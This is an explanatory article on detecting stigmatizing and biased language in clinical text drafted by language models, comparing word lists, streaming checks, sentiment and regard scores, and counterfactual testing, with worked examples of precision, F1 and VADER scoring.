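# Detecting biased language while a language model writes: word lists, sentiment and explanations compared with later correction

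## What counts as biased text and when it can be checked

Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft clinical notes, summarize hospital stays and answer patients' messages. They learned from text written by people, who sometimes describe patients with suspicion or contempt, so a model's draft can contain the same wording. Researchers have built several kinds of software to detect such wording, from word lists to classifiers that judge a phrase by its context. These detectors can check a finished draft or run while the model is still writing.

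Wording that blames, discredits, stereotypes or devalues a patient is usually called stigmatizing language. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) gives "junkie" as an explicit example and "noncompliant" as an implicit one. "Noncompliant" blames the patient for a missed dose, though it reads like a clinical fact, and leaves out whether the patient had the money or the mental capacity to follow the treatment. Patients in the United States can now read their own records, and the paper cites a survey in which 10% of patients felt judged or offended by what they read.

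### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the program computes a probability for every token it knows, given the request and everything written so far. It picks one, appends it and starts again. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, a paper on checking text during generation, put this in one line:

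yₜ ∼ p( · | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ),  t = 1, …, T

Here x is the request, yₜ is the token at step t, and T is the step at which the model stops. The prefix is the part of the answer that exists at some step before T. The complete draft is the whole sequence up to T. Streamed text is displayed while the model is still producing it, as in most chatbots. Streaming affects only the display. A hospital system that shows a note only when it is complete still generates the note token by token.

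A prefix can be ambiguous where a complete draft rarely is. For example, "Patient claims" may continue with "that the pain is worse", which casts doubt on the patient, or with "were filed with the insurer", which is harmless.

Many current models also write intermediate reasoning before the answer, by the same process, and the user may never see it. Stigmatizing language appears there too. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, examine these steps because multiple-choice tests miss the stigma in a model's underlying rationale. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) summarizes a larger test of 107 models with similar findings.

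### Demeaning wording, slanted tone and unequal treatment

People use "bias" for at least three different faults in clinical text, and a detector for one may be useless for another.

Demeaning wording is the easiest kind of biased text to identify because the offence is in particular words, which a program can search for. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) gives pairs of sentences about a hypothetical man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. One sentence reads "He is narcotic dependent and in our ED [emergency department] frequently." The neutral version gives the number of pain crises he has in a year and adds that he typically needs opioids for them.

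Text can have a slanted tone without containing any such word. In another pair from the same source, the man's girlfriend is at his side in the neutral note, but in the slanted one she is "lying on the bed with shoes on" and asking for a bus token. Each word is ordinary, and the unflattering picture comes from the choice of details. Specialists would class this sentence as stigmatizing too, so the two faults overlap, but a sensible word list would miss it because it wouldn't include ordinary words like "shoes".

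Demeaning wording and slanted tone are visible in a single text, but detecting unequal treatment requires a second text for comparison. Suppose a man and a woman have the same pain and the same history, and a model drafts a plan for each. It recommends hydromorphone, a strong opioid, for the man and ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, for the woman. Both plans are polite and a doctor might defend either one, so a reader can find the fault only by comparing them. Ideally, the two texts come from a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that are identical except for a characteristic such as race or sex. A model that was equally rude about every patient would be demeaning without treating them unequally.

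### How wording changes decisions

Biased wording and biased treatment are separate faults, but biased wording can cause biased treatment, as was first shown with human readers. In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues gave 413 medical students and residents either a neutral or a stigmatizing note about the man with sickle cell disease. Those who read the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward him (20.3 against 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35), and the residents among them also chose weaker pain treatment (4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). These figures come from the journal's *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019) and differ slightly from those in the original abstract. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, the effect appeared even in readers who recognized the language as stigmatizing.

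Two of those investigators, Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha, later joined a version of the experiment with language models as the readers. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude-4.6-Sonnet, Gemini-3.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. Clinical experts wrote one neutral note for each of four conditions that attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis, and fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm. The team then replaced neutral passages with stigmatizing ones of three types: doubt ("claims", "insists"), blame ("failed to", "refused") and maligning, meaning stereotypes and unflattering descriptions ("demanding"). Each altered note contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 such passages drawn from all three types, or 1, 4 or 7 of a single type. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.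 Including the neutral original, each note had 15 versions. The team made 128 variants of each version by changing the patient's name, age and other personal characteristics, so each model received 1,920 queries per condition.

Each query asked the model to choose among four options. For sickle cell pain, these were ketorolac, morphine, a low dose of hydromorphone, and a high dose of hydromorphone. The least intensive option scored 0, the two middle ones 50 each, and the most intensive 100. The outcome was the change in a model's score from the neutral note to the stigmatizing one.

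All nine models shifted toward less intensive care, but the size of the shift varied widely, and some models barely changed for some conditions. One stigmatizing sentence was enough for a statistically significant change, and the scores kept falling as the number of sentences rose to seven. One would expect this dose-response pattern if the wording itself were responsible. Sentences expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most, and the largest drop was for fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had fewer objective findings to rely on for that condition. The models also filled in a questionnaire, originally meant for clinicians, about attitudes toward the patient, and every model gave worse answers for every condition.

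The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's demographic characteristics. A tester who changes only race or sex in a neutral note might therefore conclude that a model treats patients alike, and miss inequality that comes from what clinicians wrote. This is a realistic worry because *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found stigmatizing language more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients.

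Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies, each on the most affected model for the condition. More reasoning before the decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

These results call for caution because the experiment rests on four invented notes, and testing 128 near-copies of a note gives more certainty about that note than about notes in general. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, except in the trials of remedies. The scale measures how much care a model selected, and more care is not always better. The substitutions also changed more than tone. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed, while in the stigmatizing one the patient "frequently overuses" it and has also been swearing at a nurse. A careful doctor might respond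 to some of these differences. This objection probably applies least to the single-sentence result, since so little of the note changes, but it still applies.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study of real patients that supports the same conclusion. Researchers paired patients of similar initial severity, using records from two emergency departments, and asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to deteriorate. Adding that a patient visited the department often, or had a history of psychiatric emergencies, made the models more likely to give low priority to the patient who was in fact at higher risk. Fact and wording are mixed here too, since "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describe different clinical situations. The study is therefore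 better evidence about stigmatized information than about phrasing.

### When a check can act

It is therefore worth catching a bad sentence before the next reader, human or machine, relies on it, and the earliest opportunity is during generation. A check can use the prefix or the model's internal state, meaning the numbers the network computes to produce the next token. Reading the internal state requires access to the inside of the model, and *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a detector is tied to the model it was made for. A check on the prefix needs only the text and can run after every token or, as in the system of Yu and colleagues, after every sentence. Both papers deal with dangerous content such as instructions for crime, so their streaming detectors show what is technically possible but provide little evidence about detecting stigma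 in clinical notes.

A check can also run on the complete draft before anyone receives it. This gives the detector the full context but delays the answer. Kavumba and colleagues explain that software that streams text must either hold the answer back until the check is done or display words that the check may later flag. Yu and colleagues compromise with a buffer that releases each sentence once it has passed, while the model continues with the next.

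A check after delivery can still correct the record, but by then someone has read the text and it may have spread. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians enter only 18% of inpatient progress notes by hand and import or copy most of the rest, so one phrase can be repeated in years of notes.

The phrase "real time" is used for both of the first two stages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses it for a verdict on each token as the model produces it. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a tool that alerts a clinician to stigmatizing language in a draft note. The most accurate detector in that study took 4.8 seconds per note on average, which is fast enough for a doctor about to sign a draft but far too slow to check every token. "Check during generation" is a clearer name for anything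 that acts before the answer is complete. "Post-hoc correction" covers any change to a complete draft, whether or not someone has already read it.

### How to score a detector

Whenever it runs, a detector makes two kinds of mistake: it misses biased text and it flags innocent text. Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing language in about 1 of 40 hospital admission notes, so take 4,000 notes of which 100 are biased, and an invented detector with these results:

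| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased notes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unbiased notes | 195 | 3,705 | 3,900 |
| All notes | 285 | 3,715 | 4,000 |

The true positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of biased notes that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of unbiased notes that it flags: 195 of 3,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and here it is only 90 of 285, or 32%. Two alarms in three are false, although the detector is wrong about just one unbiased note in twenty, because there are so many unbiased notes. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

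F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector's F1 is 0.47. Its accuracy, the share of all notes it judges correctly, is 95%, which is lower than the 97.5% a program would reach by never flagging anything.

On 100 biased and 100 unbiased notes, the same detector raises only 5 false alarms, so its precision rises to 95% and its F1 to 0.92 even though the detector is no better. Sethi and colleagues' results show a similar effect. Their best detector had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for stigmatizing notes and the F1 for the others) of 0.978 on a set of notes that was half stigmatizing, but only 0.759 on the full collection from the same hospital system, where 0.72% of notes were stigmatizing. Both sets contained the same 2,072 stigmatizing notes, so the entire drop came from false alarms among the additional unbiased notes. The published figures imply that only a little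 over a third of the flags in the full collection were correct.

The true share of biased notes is uncertain. Himmelstein and colleagues searched for a short list of well-documented terms about three conditions and found them in 1 in 40 notes, which they consider a likely underestimate. A larger study that Chen and colleagues cite found stigmatizing language in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on the type of note. In Chen and colleagues' own test set, 64% of sentences were stigmatizing because the data set's creators had picked sentences that contained suspicious words. On those sentences, a program that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.78 for the stigmatizing class.

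## Finding demeaning words with word lists

The simplest way to detect demeaning wording is with a lexicon, a fixed list of words and phrases that a program searches for. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the terms and deciding what a match means.

### Building the list

Researchers don't agree on which terms belong on a list of demeaning words. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published lists and counted 321 different terms. Only 45 appeared on at least two lists, and only three ("unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent") appeared on all four. Two hospitals that report how often their notes contain stigmatizing language may therefore be counting different terms.

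Chen, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting HIV-Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models*, describe a fairly thorough way to build a list. HIV specialists first wrote down terms, drawing partly on existing questionnaires about stigma. The team then read random batches of notes and added terms until new batches yielded none. They then looked for synonyms with word embeddings, which represent each word as a series of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. After clinicians reviewed the list, 91 words remained. The team was looking for stigma that patients experience, such as fear of telling their family, rather than demeaning wording by clinicians, but the same steps would work for either. Of 1,332 sentences that contained a listed word, reviewers confirmed only 230 as about stigma.

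Software can propose many terms quickly, but people still have to remove the unsuitable ones. Walker (2024), in *Using natural language processing to detect stigmatizing provider language*, used an embedding program and GPT-3.5 to expand a set of words from the literature. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) reports 180 candidate labels for patients, which reviewers cut to 83. The candidates included "invalid", which can also describe a test result.

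A word list also needs variants of each term, including plurals, verb forms, alternative spellings and common misspellings. The 89-term list in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records* (Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues, 2023) includes both "drug seeking" and "drug-seeking", as well as the misspelling "adament".

### From a match to a flag

Before searching, the program normalizes the text so that trivial differences don't hide a match. Harrigian and colleagues convert everything to lower case and to a basic character set without accents or curly quotation marks. They then search with regular expressions, which are patterns that each cover a family of strings. For example, the pattern

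\bclaim(s|ed|ing)?\b

matches "claim", "claims", "claimed" and "claiming". The symbol \b stands for the edge of a word and prevents a match inside "disclaimer". A phrase such as "poor historian", a common label for a patient who gives an unclear account, matches only if its words are next to each other.

A match shows that a word is present, but not that it is demeaning in context. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched AI-drafted notes for a list of 251 terms. The most frequent matches included "control", "believes" and "failure", and even "non-alcoholic" counted as a match. A usable detector therefore needs rules for at least four situations.

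Negation is the most familiar cause of false alarms. A simple rule discards a match if "not", "no" or "denies" appears in the few words before it. Harrigian and colleagues' annotators classed "not combative or belligerent" as neutral, although by their definition of that class, such a phrase insinuates that someone expected bad behavior. So the rule removes many false alarms but occasionally discards a phrase that is demeaning.

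A demeaning word in a clinical note may be the patient's own. Sethi and colleagues did not count a note in which a patient feels "stinking drunk", because the patient had used those words. But quotation marks are an unreliable way to identify such cases, because clinicians often report a patient's words without them and sometimes use them to cast doubt on what the patient said.

A listed word may also describe someone other than the patient. In "Patient's friend insisted she go to the hospital", "insisted" describes the friend. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) gives examples in which "unwilling" is neutral when describing a relative but stigmatizing when describing the patient.

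Medical record software also inserts preset text from templates. Gogia and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, read 15 patients' charts by hand to find terms that came from templates or from the names of diagnoses, and dropped those terms from their list. Dropping them makes sense in a study of how clinicians write, but less sense in a tool that protects patients, because patients read the template's words too.

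### Matching text as it arrives

Matching a word list against a complete draft is straightforward. But during generation, a word may arrive as several tokens, such as "non", "compl" and "iant" for "noncompliant", and it may split differently after a space or with a capital letter. The matcher should therefore join the tokens into text and search that.

Phrases cause a second problem. If the program displays "poor" before the model writes the next word, which might be "historian" or "appetite", it can no longer stop the whole phrase "poor historian". The program therefore usually holds back the longest ending of the text that could still be the beginning of a listed term. It also waits for the end of the word, in case "historian" turns out to be "historians".

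Suppose that the list contains "combative", "noncompliant" and "poor historian", and that a model writes "Pt was not combative but is a poor historian." (The division into pieces below is invented, and real models differ.)

| New piece | Held back | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Pt / was / not | nothing | displays each piece |
| comb | comb | waits |
| ative | combative | waits for the edge of the word |
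| but | nothing | finds "combative" with "not" before it, and displays the text |
| is / a | nothing | displays each piece |
| poor | poor | waits |
| histor | poor histor | waits |
| ian | poor historian | waits for the edge of the word |
| . | poor historian. | finds "poor historian" and flags it before display |

The delay is at most the length of the longest listed term plus one token, which a reader would hardly notice. The program must treat the end of the answer as the edge of a word, or it would miss a listed term that comes last.

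The example also shows how a crude negation rule fails. "Not" is five words before "poor", so a rule that checks the previous five words for a negation would discard the match on "poor historian" as well. A better rule stops checking when it reaches "but".

Negation usually comes before the word it affects, so the matcher can handle it immediately, but other clues come after the word. Harrigian and colleagues gave their annotators up to ten words on either side of each term because pilot runs showed that this was nearly always enough. During generation, the ten words after the term don't exist yet. A program must wait for them before it can interpret an ambiguous word such as "claims", which takes much longer than waiting for a phrase to end.

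### How often a match is really stigmatizing

The dataset of Harrigian and colleagues gives a measure of what a bare match is worth. They searched 331,794 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital for their 89 terms and sampled 5,043 matches, usually described as sentences. A clinician and two research assistants then labeled them. They judged 3,249 of the sentences, or 64.4%, to be stigmatizing. The share varied with the kind of term:

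| Kind of term | Examples | Sentences | Stigmatizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt or stubbornness | claims, insists | 1,250 | 91% |
| Following medical advice | adherence, refused | 1,603 | 56% |
| Behavior and demeanor | combative, pleasant | 2,190 | 56% |

A program that flagged every match would thus be wrong in one matched sentence out of three. The error rate varies widely between terms. "Claims" cast doubt on the patient in 178 of 186 sentences, but "claim" did in only 36 of 70. "Aggressive" was nearly useless. The annotators excluded it in 53 of 60 cases, probably because in hospital notes it often describes a treatment or a disease.

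The figure of 64.4% does not apply to ordinary notes. Harrigian and colleagues capped the number of matches they sampled for each term, so a term's share of the dataset does not reflect how often clinicians use it. For example, the dataset has 50 sentences for "angrily" and only 60 for "angry". Their list also includes words of praise such as "lovely", because they wanted to study positive descriptions too. Of the 1,794 sentences that were not stigmatizing, 648 described the patient favorably, and a list of only demeaning words would not have matched many of those.

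A more serious limitation is that every sentence in the dataset contains a listed term. Let M be the number of stigmatizing passages that contain a listed term and U the number that do not. The true positive rate of a program that flags every match is

M / (M + U)

U is zero in this dataset because of how it was built, so the program scores 100% and would do so even if the list missed most of the stigmatizing language in the hospital. The dataset can help to show which matches are false alarms, but not how much biased language contains no listed term. Chen and colleagues tested their detectors on the same sentences, so their results have the same limitation.

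To estimate U, someone has to read notes without a word list. Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,771 notes about labor and birth in *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*. One passage they marked reads "missed nutrition appt again says she doesn't want to go". Another describes a baby's father as "not as involved as he should be". No word in either passage is demeaning by itself. So U is certainly not zero, but its size depends on who is reading. The annotators initially agreed on only 72% of cases, which the researchers call fair agreement after allowing for chance. Harrigian and colleagues' annotators, in contrast, agreed very closely about sentences chosen by keyword.

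Scroggins and colleagues then used 200 confirmed passages to search for others with similar meaning. Of the 93 closest candidates, 64 were correct. This is a promising way to find passages that a word list misses, although 41 of the 64 were examples of respectful language, not stigma.

### Keyword search against language models

Sethi and colleagues compared a word list directly with language models. They searched about 2.1 million intensive-care notes for terms from a US National Institute on Drug Abuse guide to writing about addiction, and found at least one term in 42,641 notes. They then applied rules about quotation, speaker and context, had an addiction specialist review unclear cases, and labeled 38,552 of these notes as stigmatizing. They added about 34,500 notes with no listed term and labeled them as not stigmatizing.

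They tested three main methods. The first was a keyword search. The second was a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, that received the guide's advice in its prompt. The third was the same model after fine-tuning, meaning further training on the labeled notes. They also tried the keyword search and the fine-tuned model on 288,130 notes from the University of Wisconsin. The scores are macro F1:

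| Test notes | Keyword search | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, full test set | 0.680 | 0.890 | 0.970 |
| Boston, only notes with a listed term | 0.340 | 0.690 | 0.896 |
| Wisconsin, half stigmatizing | 0.849 | not tested | 0.978 |
| Wisconsin, all notes | 0.699 | not tested | 0.759 |

The fine-tuned model scored higher in every comparison, but the first row probably exaggerates its advantage. The labels came from a keyword search, so a program that repeated that search would find every stigmatizing note and would be wrong only on notes that use a listed term without stigmatizing the patient. Based on the published counts, such a program would score about 0.95 on the whole dataset, or about 0.86 on the test set, though the test set counts don't quite agree with the others. The study's own keyword search split notes at spaces and compared one piece at a time,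 so it could not match a phrase such as "alcohol abuse", or "drunk" with a comma attached. This is most likely why it scored far lower.

The second row is better evidence that reading the context helps, though the test limits the keyword score. Every note in it contains a listed term, so a keyword search flags them all and never identifies a harmless one. Its macro F1 therefore cannot exceed 0.5, however good the list. The fine-tuned model's 0.896 is impressive because the model had to distinguish a "junky" cough from a demeaning label. On the full Wisconsin collection, where stigmatizing notes are rare, its lead over the keyword search shrinks to 0.06.

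The study also shows some of the bias that keyword-based labels miss. The addiction specialist reviewed notes that a model had flagged as stigmatizing but the label had not. Of the 93 such notes flagged by the fine-tuned model, 10 were stigmatizing, as were 22 of the 186 flagged by the prompted model. Many of the stigmatizing phrases, such as "drug-seeking behavior", were not in the guide. Because the specialist reviewed only notes that a model had flagged, the review could not find bias that both the list and the models missed.

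### Filtering out the wrong meanings

Some false alarms occur because a word has several unrelated meanings. Choosing the right one from the context is called word-sense disambiguation. In *Towards Fairer Health Recommendations*, Butts, Emdad and colleagues (2024) tried it on teaching materials from a medical school. They looked for biased teaching about groups, such as treating race as a stand-in for genetics, rather than demeaning wording about a patient.

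The researchers needed unbiased examples to train a bias detector, and they took some from unannotated sentences containing words such as "white" or "black". Many of these sentences had nothing to do with race, such as those about the white matter of the spinal cord. A detector trained on them might learn to tell anatomy from people, which is much easier than telling biased statements about people from fair ones. The researchers therefore trained a filter to keep only sentences in which the word referred to race or ethnicity.

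The filter worked well, with an F1 of 0.967, though on a test set of only about 50 sentences. One of its few mistakes was to classify "American Heart Association" as a reference to ethnicity. Yet it hardly changed the performance of the best bias detector, whose F1 was 0.650 with the filter and 0.652 without it. Recall rose slightly and precision fell slightly. Butts and colleagues used the filter only to clean training data and only for race terms, so they did not test its most obvious use with a word list, which is to check each match before flagging the text.

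### Are word lists obsolete?

Language models have largely made word lists obsolete for judging ambiguous words, but lists still work tolerably for less ambiguous ones. Harrigian and colleagues tested a program that ignored context and gave each term the label it had most often received in the training data. For words about behavior and demeanor in the Boston notes, such as "belligerent", it reached a macro F1 of 0.83, against 0.86 for a model that read the surrounding text. The gap was larger in notes from Johns Hopkins (0.82 against 0.93). It was larger still for terms of doubt and stubbornness in the Boston notes, such as "insists", where the program did badly (0.55 against 0.78).

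Lists are also fast. In Sethi and colleagues' study, the keyword search took less than a thousandth of a second per note, while the prompted model took 3.4 seconds and the fine-tuned one 4.8. Only the list could run after every token without slowing the writing. A list's flags are also easy to understand because the program can point to the exact term, and a clinician who disagrees can say why. If "aggressive" causes too many false alarms, someone can delete it from the list in a minute, whereas retraining the fine-tuned model took about six hours on eight graphics processors.

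Gogia and colleagues chose a list for these practical reasons. They searched 15 million notes from New York's public hospitals for nine terms that are nearly always negative, such as "belligerent" and "difficult patient", and found them in 0.6% of notes, which they acknowledge is probably an undercount. But the search showed where the wording was concentrated, and the hospitals can easily repeat it to see whether the wording becomes rarer. The hospitals have also begun replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in their templates. An undercount matters little when a hospital compares its own figures over time, but much more if the nine terms are the only check on a draft.

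## Measuring tone with sentiment and valence scores

A sentiment score rates how positive or negative a whole text sounds, so it may catch a slanted description of a patient that contains no word from a list of demeaning terms. Free programs can score thousands of drafts quickly, and researchers have used them to test whether models write differently about different groups. However, these scores don't measure respect, since a respectful description of a patient can sound negative and a belittling one can sound positive.

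### How a program scores tone

VADER, a popular program designed for social media posts, starts from a word list. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of about 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to +4. They dropped those whose ratings averaged zero or varied widely, which left just over 7,500. The average rating is 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

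The program adds up the ratings of the listed words in a text, with a few adjustments for grammar. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, multiply a word's rating by −0.74 if one of the three words before it is a negation such as "not". "Very" directly before a word moves its rating 0.293 further from zero. "But" halves the ratings of the words before it and raises those after it by half, so the score of an unfinished sentence can change abruptly when "but" arrives. A last step converts the sum x to a number between −1 and +1:

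score = x / √(x² + 15)

For "The soup is good", x is 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / √18.61, or 0.44. For "The soup is not good", x is 1.9 × −0.74, or −1.41, and the score is −0.34.

TextBlob, another common program, uses a list of 2,918 words by default and averages their scores instead of adding them. In *Counting Feeling*, Moro traces the list to two researchers who scored frequent adjectives from Dutch book reviews by hand, then did the same for other languages, including English. Some of the scores are odd. For example, "airheaded" has a positive score of 0.5, and the sentences "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" both score −0.15. A score of 0.0 can mean that the text contains no listed word, rather than that its tone is neutral.

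A trained classifier learns from labeled examples instead of using ratings of single words. TextBlob includes a simple one, a naive Bayes classifier trained on movie reviews. It estimates how common each word is in positive and in negative reviews, and multiplies the ratios:

P(positive) / P(negative) = prior odds × ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | positive) / P(wᵢ | negative)

Here wᵢ is the i-th word, and the prior odds are the odds before reading any words. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, that "moving" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, and that "slow" occurs in 4% and 12%. A text containing both words, judged on these two words alone, has odds of 4 × ⅓, or 4 to 3, of being positive, which is a probability of 57%.

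A sentiment classifier's probability measures how confident the classifier is, not how strong the feeling is. Moro gave an older classifier a dry academic sentence defining sentiment analysis, and it returned a 99% probability of "positive". Newer classifiers such as DistilBERT, a small neural network, process all the words of a sentence together, so they can take word order into account. They also output a probability and depend on the examples their makers chose, so a network trained on movie reviews has learned what reviewers like and is a poor guide to how doctors should write.

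### Tone is not respect

The following two invented sentences are about the same adult patient. In both, "good" is the only word with a VADER rating, and the "not" before it in the first sentence makes that rating negative.

| Sentence | VADER score | Attitude toward the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The prognosis is not good, and Mrs. Lee has decided to go home. | −0.34 | respectful |
| She is a good girl and took all her pills. | +0.44 | condescending |

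A program that flagged negative text would wrongly flag the first sentence, which gives bad news but treats Mrs. Lee as someone who makes her own decisions. It would miss the second, which praises her as one would praise a child.

Sentiment is the tone of the text as a whole. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard, which measures how favorably a text presents a particular person or group. In research on clinical notes, valence is the judgment a single phrase conveys about the patient, which can be stigmatizing, privileging (favorable) or neutral. One note can contain both privileging and stigmatizing phrases, and telling them apart usually takes a classifier trained on clinical text. Hutto and Gilbert use "valence" differently, for a word's rating on their scale from −4 to +4.

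Sheng and colleagues give examples in which sentiment and regard have opposite signs. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard for XYZ. To compare the two more broadly, they had people label sentences from early language models for both, and kept 302 with a clear label. In sentences about a person's reputation, the human labels for sentiment and regard almost coincided, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean identical order). In sentences about a person's job, the correlation was only 0.70, because a job can carry social stigma without any emotional wording. VADER's scores matched regard less well than the human sentiment labels did, with correlations of 0.69 for reputation and 0.54 for jobs. So VADER misjudges sentiment, and even a perfect sentiment score would sometimes be the wrong measure.

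The team also trained a regard classifier on 212 of the sentences, and it was right just under 80% of the time on a test set of only 30. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses a classifier trained on the same data and subtracts the negative regard in a reference text from Wikipedia, so that a grim subject does not count against the model. The same subtraction might suit summaries of medical records, since the records may also be grim. But a classifier trained on sentences about jobs and reputations may not flag "good girl" as an insult.

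Scientific peer review poses a similar problem, since reviewers have to criticize papers without demeaning the people who wrote them. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) tested a sentiment classifier as a detector of toxic sentences in reviews. The classifier agreed with the human labels barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.04 under one decision rule and 0.12 under another (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

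The most relevant recent test, *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), used 470 texts from news sites and Reddit that mention one of six mental health conditions, including depression and schizophrenia. Specialists judged 87 of the texts stigmatizing. These judgments had no statistically significant association with general sentiment, sentiment toward a specific target, or predictions of hate speech. Their correlation with toxicity scores, which estimate how abusive a text is, was only 0.06. The sample is large enough that this result makes a strong association with toxicity unlikely, but the study could have missed a weak one.

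Current language models did better than this but mistook negative subjects for stigma. With only a bare description of the task, GPT-5.5 found 86% of the stigmatizing texts, but it flagged about 57% of all texts when only 19% were stigmatizing. One false alarm in the study was a question about whether cannabis use could lead to schizophrenia. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 102 false alarms when its prompt contained a definition of stigma. Adding examples and the annotators' decision rules cut these to 47, but the number of stigmatizing texts it missed rose from 40 to 56. Baes and colleagues deliberately included difficult texts, including some on which models disagreed, so error rates on ordinary posts may be lower. Clinical notes are probably harder in one respect, because nearly all of them discuss a negative subject.

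### Comparing answers about similar patients

A score that is unreliable for one text may still be useful for comparing many. If a scorer makes the same mistakes for every group, the mistakes largely cancel out in the difference. Testers therefore give a model counterfactual pairs and score both answers. For N pairs, the mean sentiment gap is

mean gap = (1/N) × Σᵢ [S(aᵢ) − S(bᵢ)]

where S is the sentiment score, aᵢ is the answer when the i-th patient belongs to group A, and bᵢ is the answer when the same patient belongs to group B. With four invented patients:

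| Patient | Score as group A | Score as group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.325 | +0.05 |

The answers for group A are slightly more positive on average, but four pairs are too few to prove anything, because a model often words its answer differently when it receives the same request twice. Repeating identical requests would show how large a gap arises by chance.

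A mean can also hide differences. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, that every answer for group A scores 0.5, while half the answers for group B score 0.2 and half 0.8. The mean gap is zero, but patients in group B get very uneven answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, therefore compare the whole distributions of scores with a measure called the Wasserstein-1 distance:

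W₁ = average over τ of | P(S(a) > τ) − P(S(b) > τ) |

Here τ is a cutoff that takes every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. For each cutoff, the formula compares the shares of answers that score above it. In the example, the shares differ by 0.5 for every cutoff between 0.2 and 0.8, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Huang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model, continue a sentence about a friend 1,000 times for a baker and 1,000 times for an accountant. The distance was 0.13, and the continuations for the baker were more positive. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, includes the same measure in langfair, a free program for testing a model on an organization's own requests.

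Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, applied counterfactual inputs to medicine. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-1.0-pro and Llama3-70b to write discharge instructions using data from 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. Each model received each patient's data four times, with only the race or ethnicity changed: African American, Asian, Hispanic white or non-Hispanic white. This produced 400 sets of instructions per model.

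The researchers used TextBlob to score how positive and how subjective each text was. They also compared reading difficulty, length, the most frequent words, and the number of named entities, such as people, places and organizations. For positivity, the p-values ranged from 0.34 to 0.82, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the number of named entities in GPT-4's answers differed significantly (p = 0.047), and no two groups differed significantly once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper gives figures for 28 main tests, so one result just under 0.05 is about what chance would produce.

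This is reassuring about large differences in tone, but the study could easily have missed small ones. Hanna and colleagues warn that 100 encounters may be too few. Their sentiment tests also treated the four groups as different patients, although each group contained the same 100. Subtracting the scores patient by patient, as in the formula for the mean gap, would have removed the variation between patients and made a small gap easier to detect. The four models are also several generations old.

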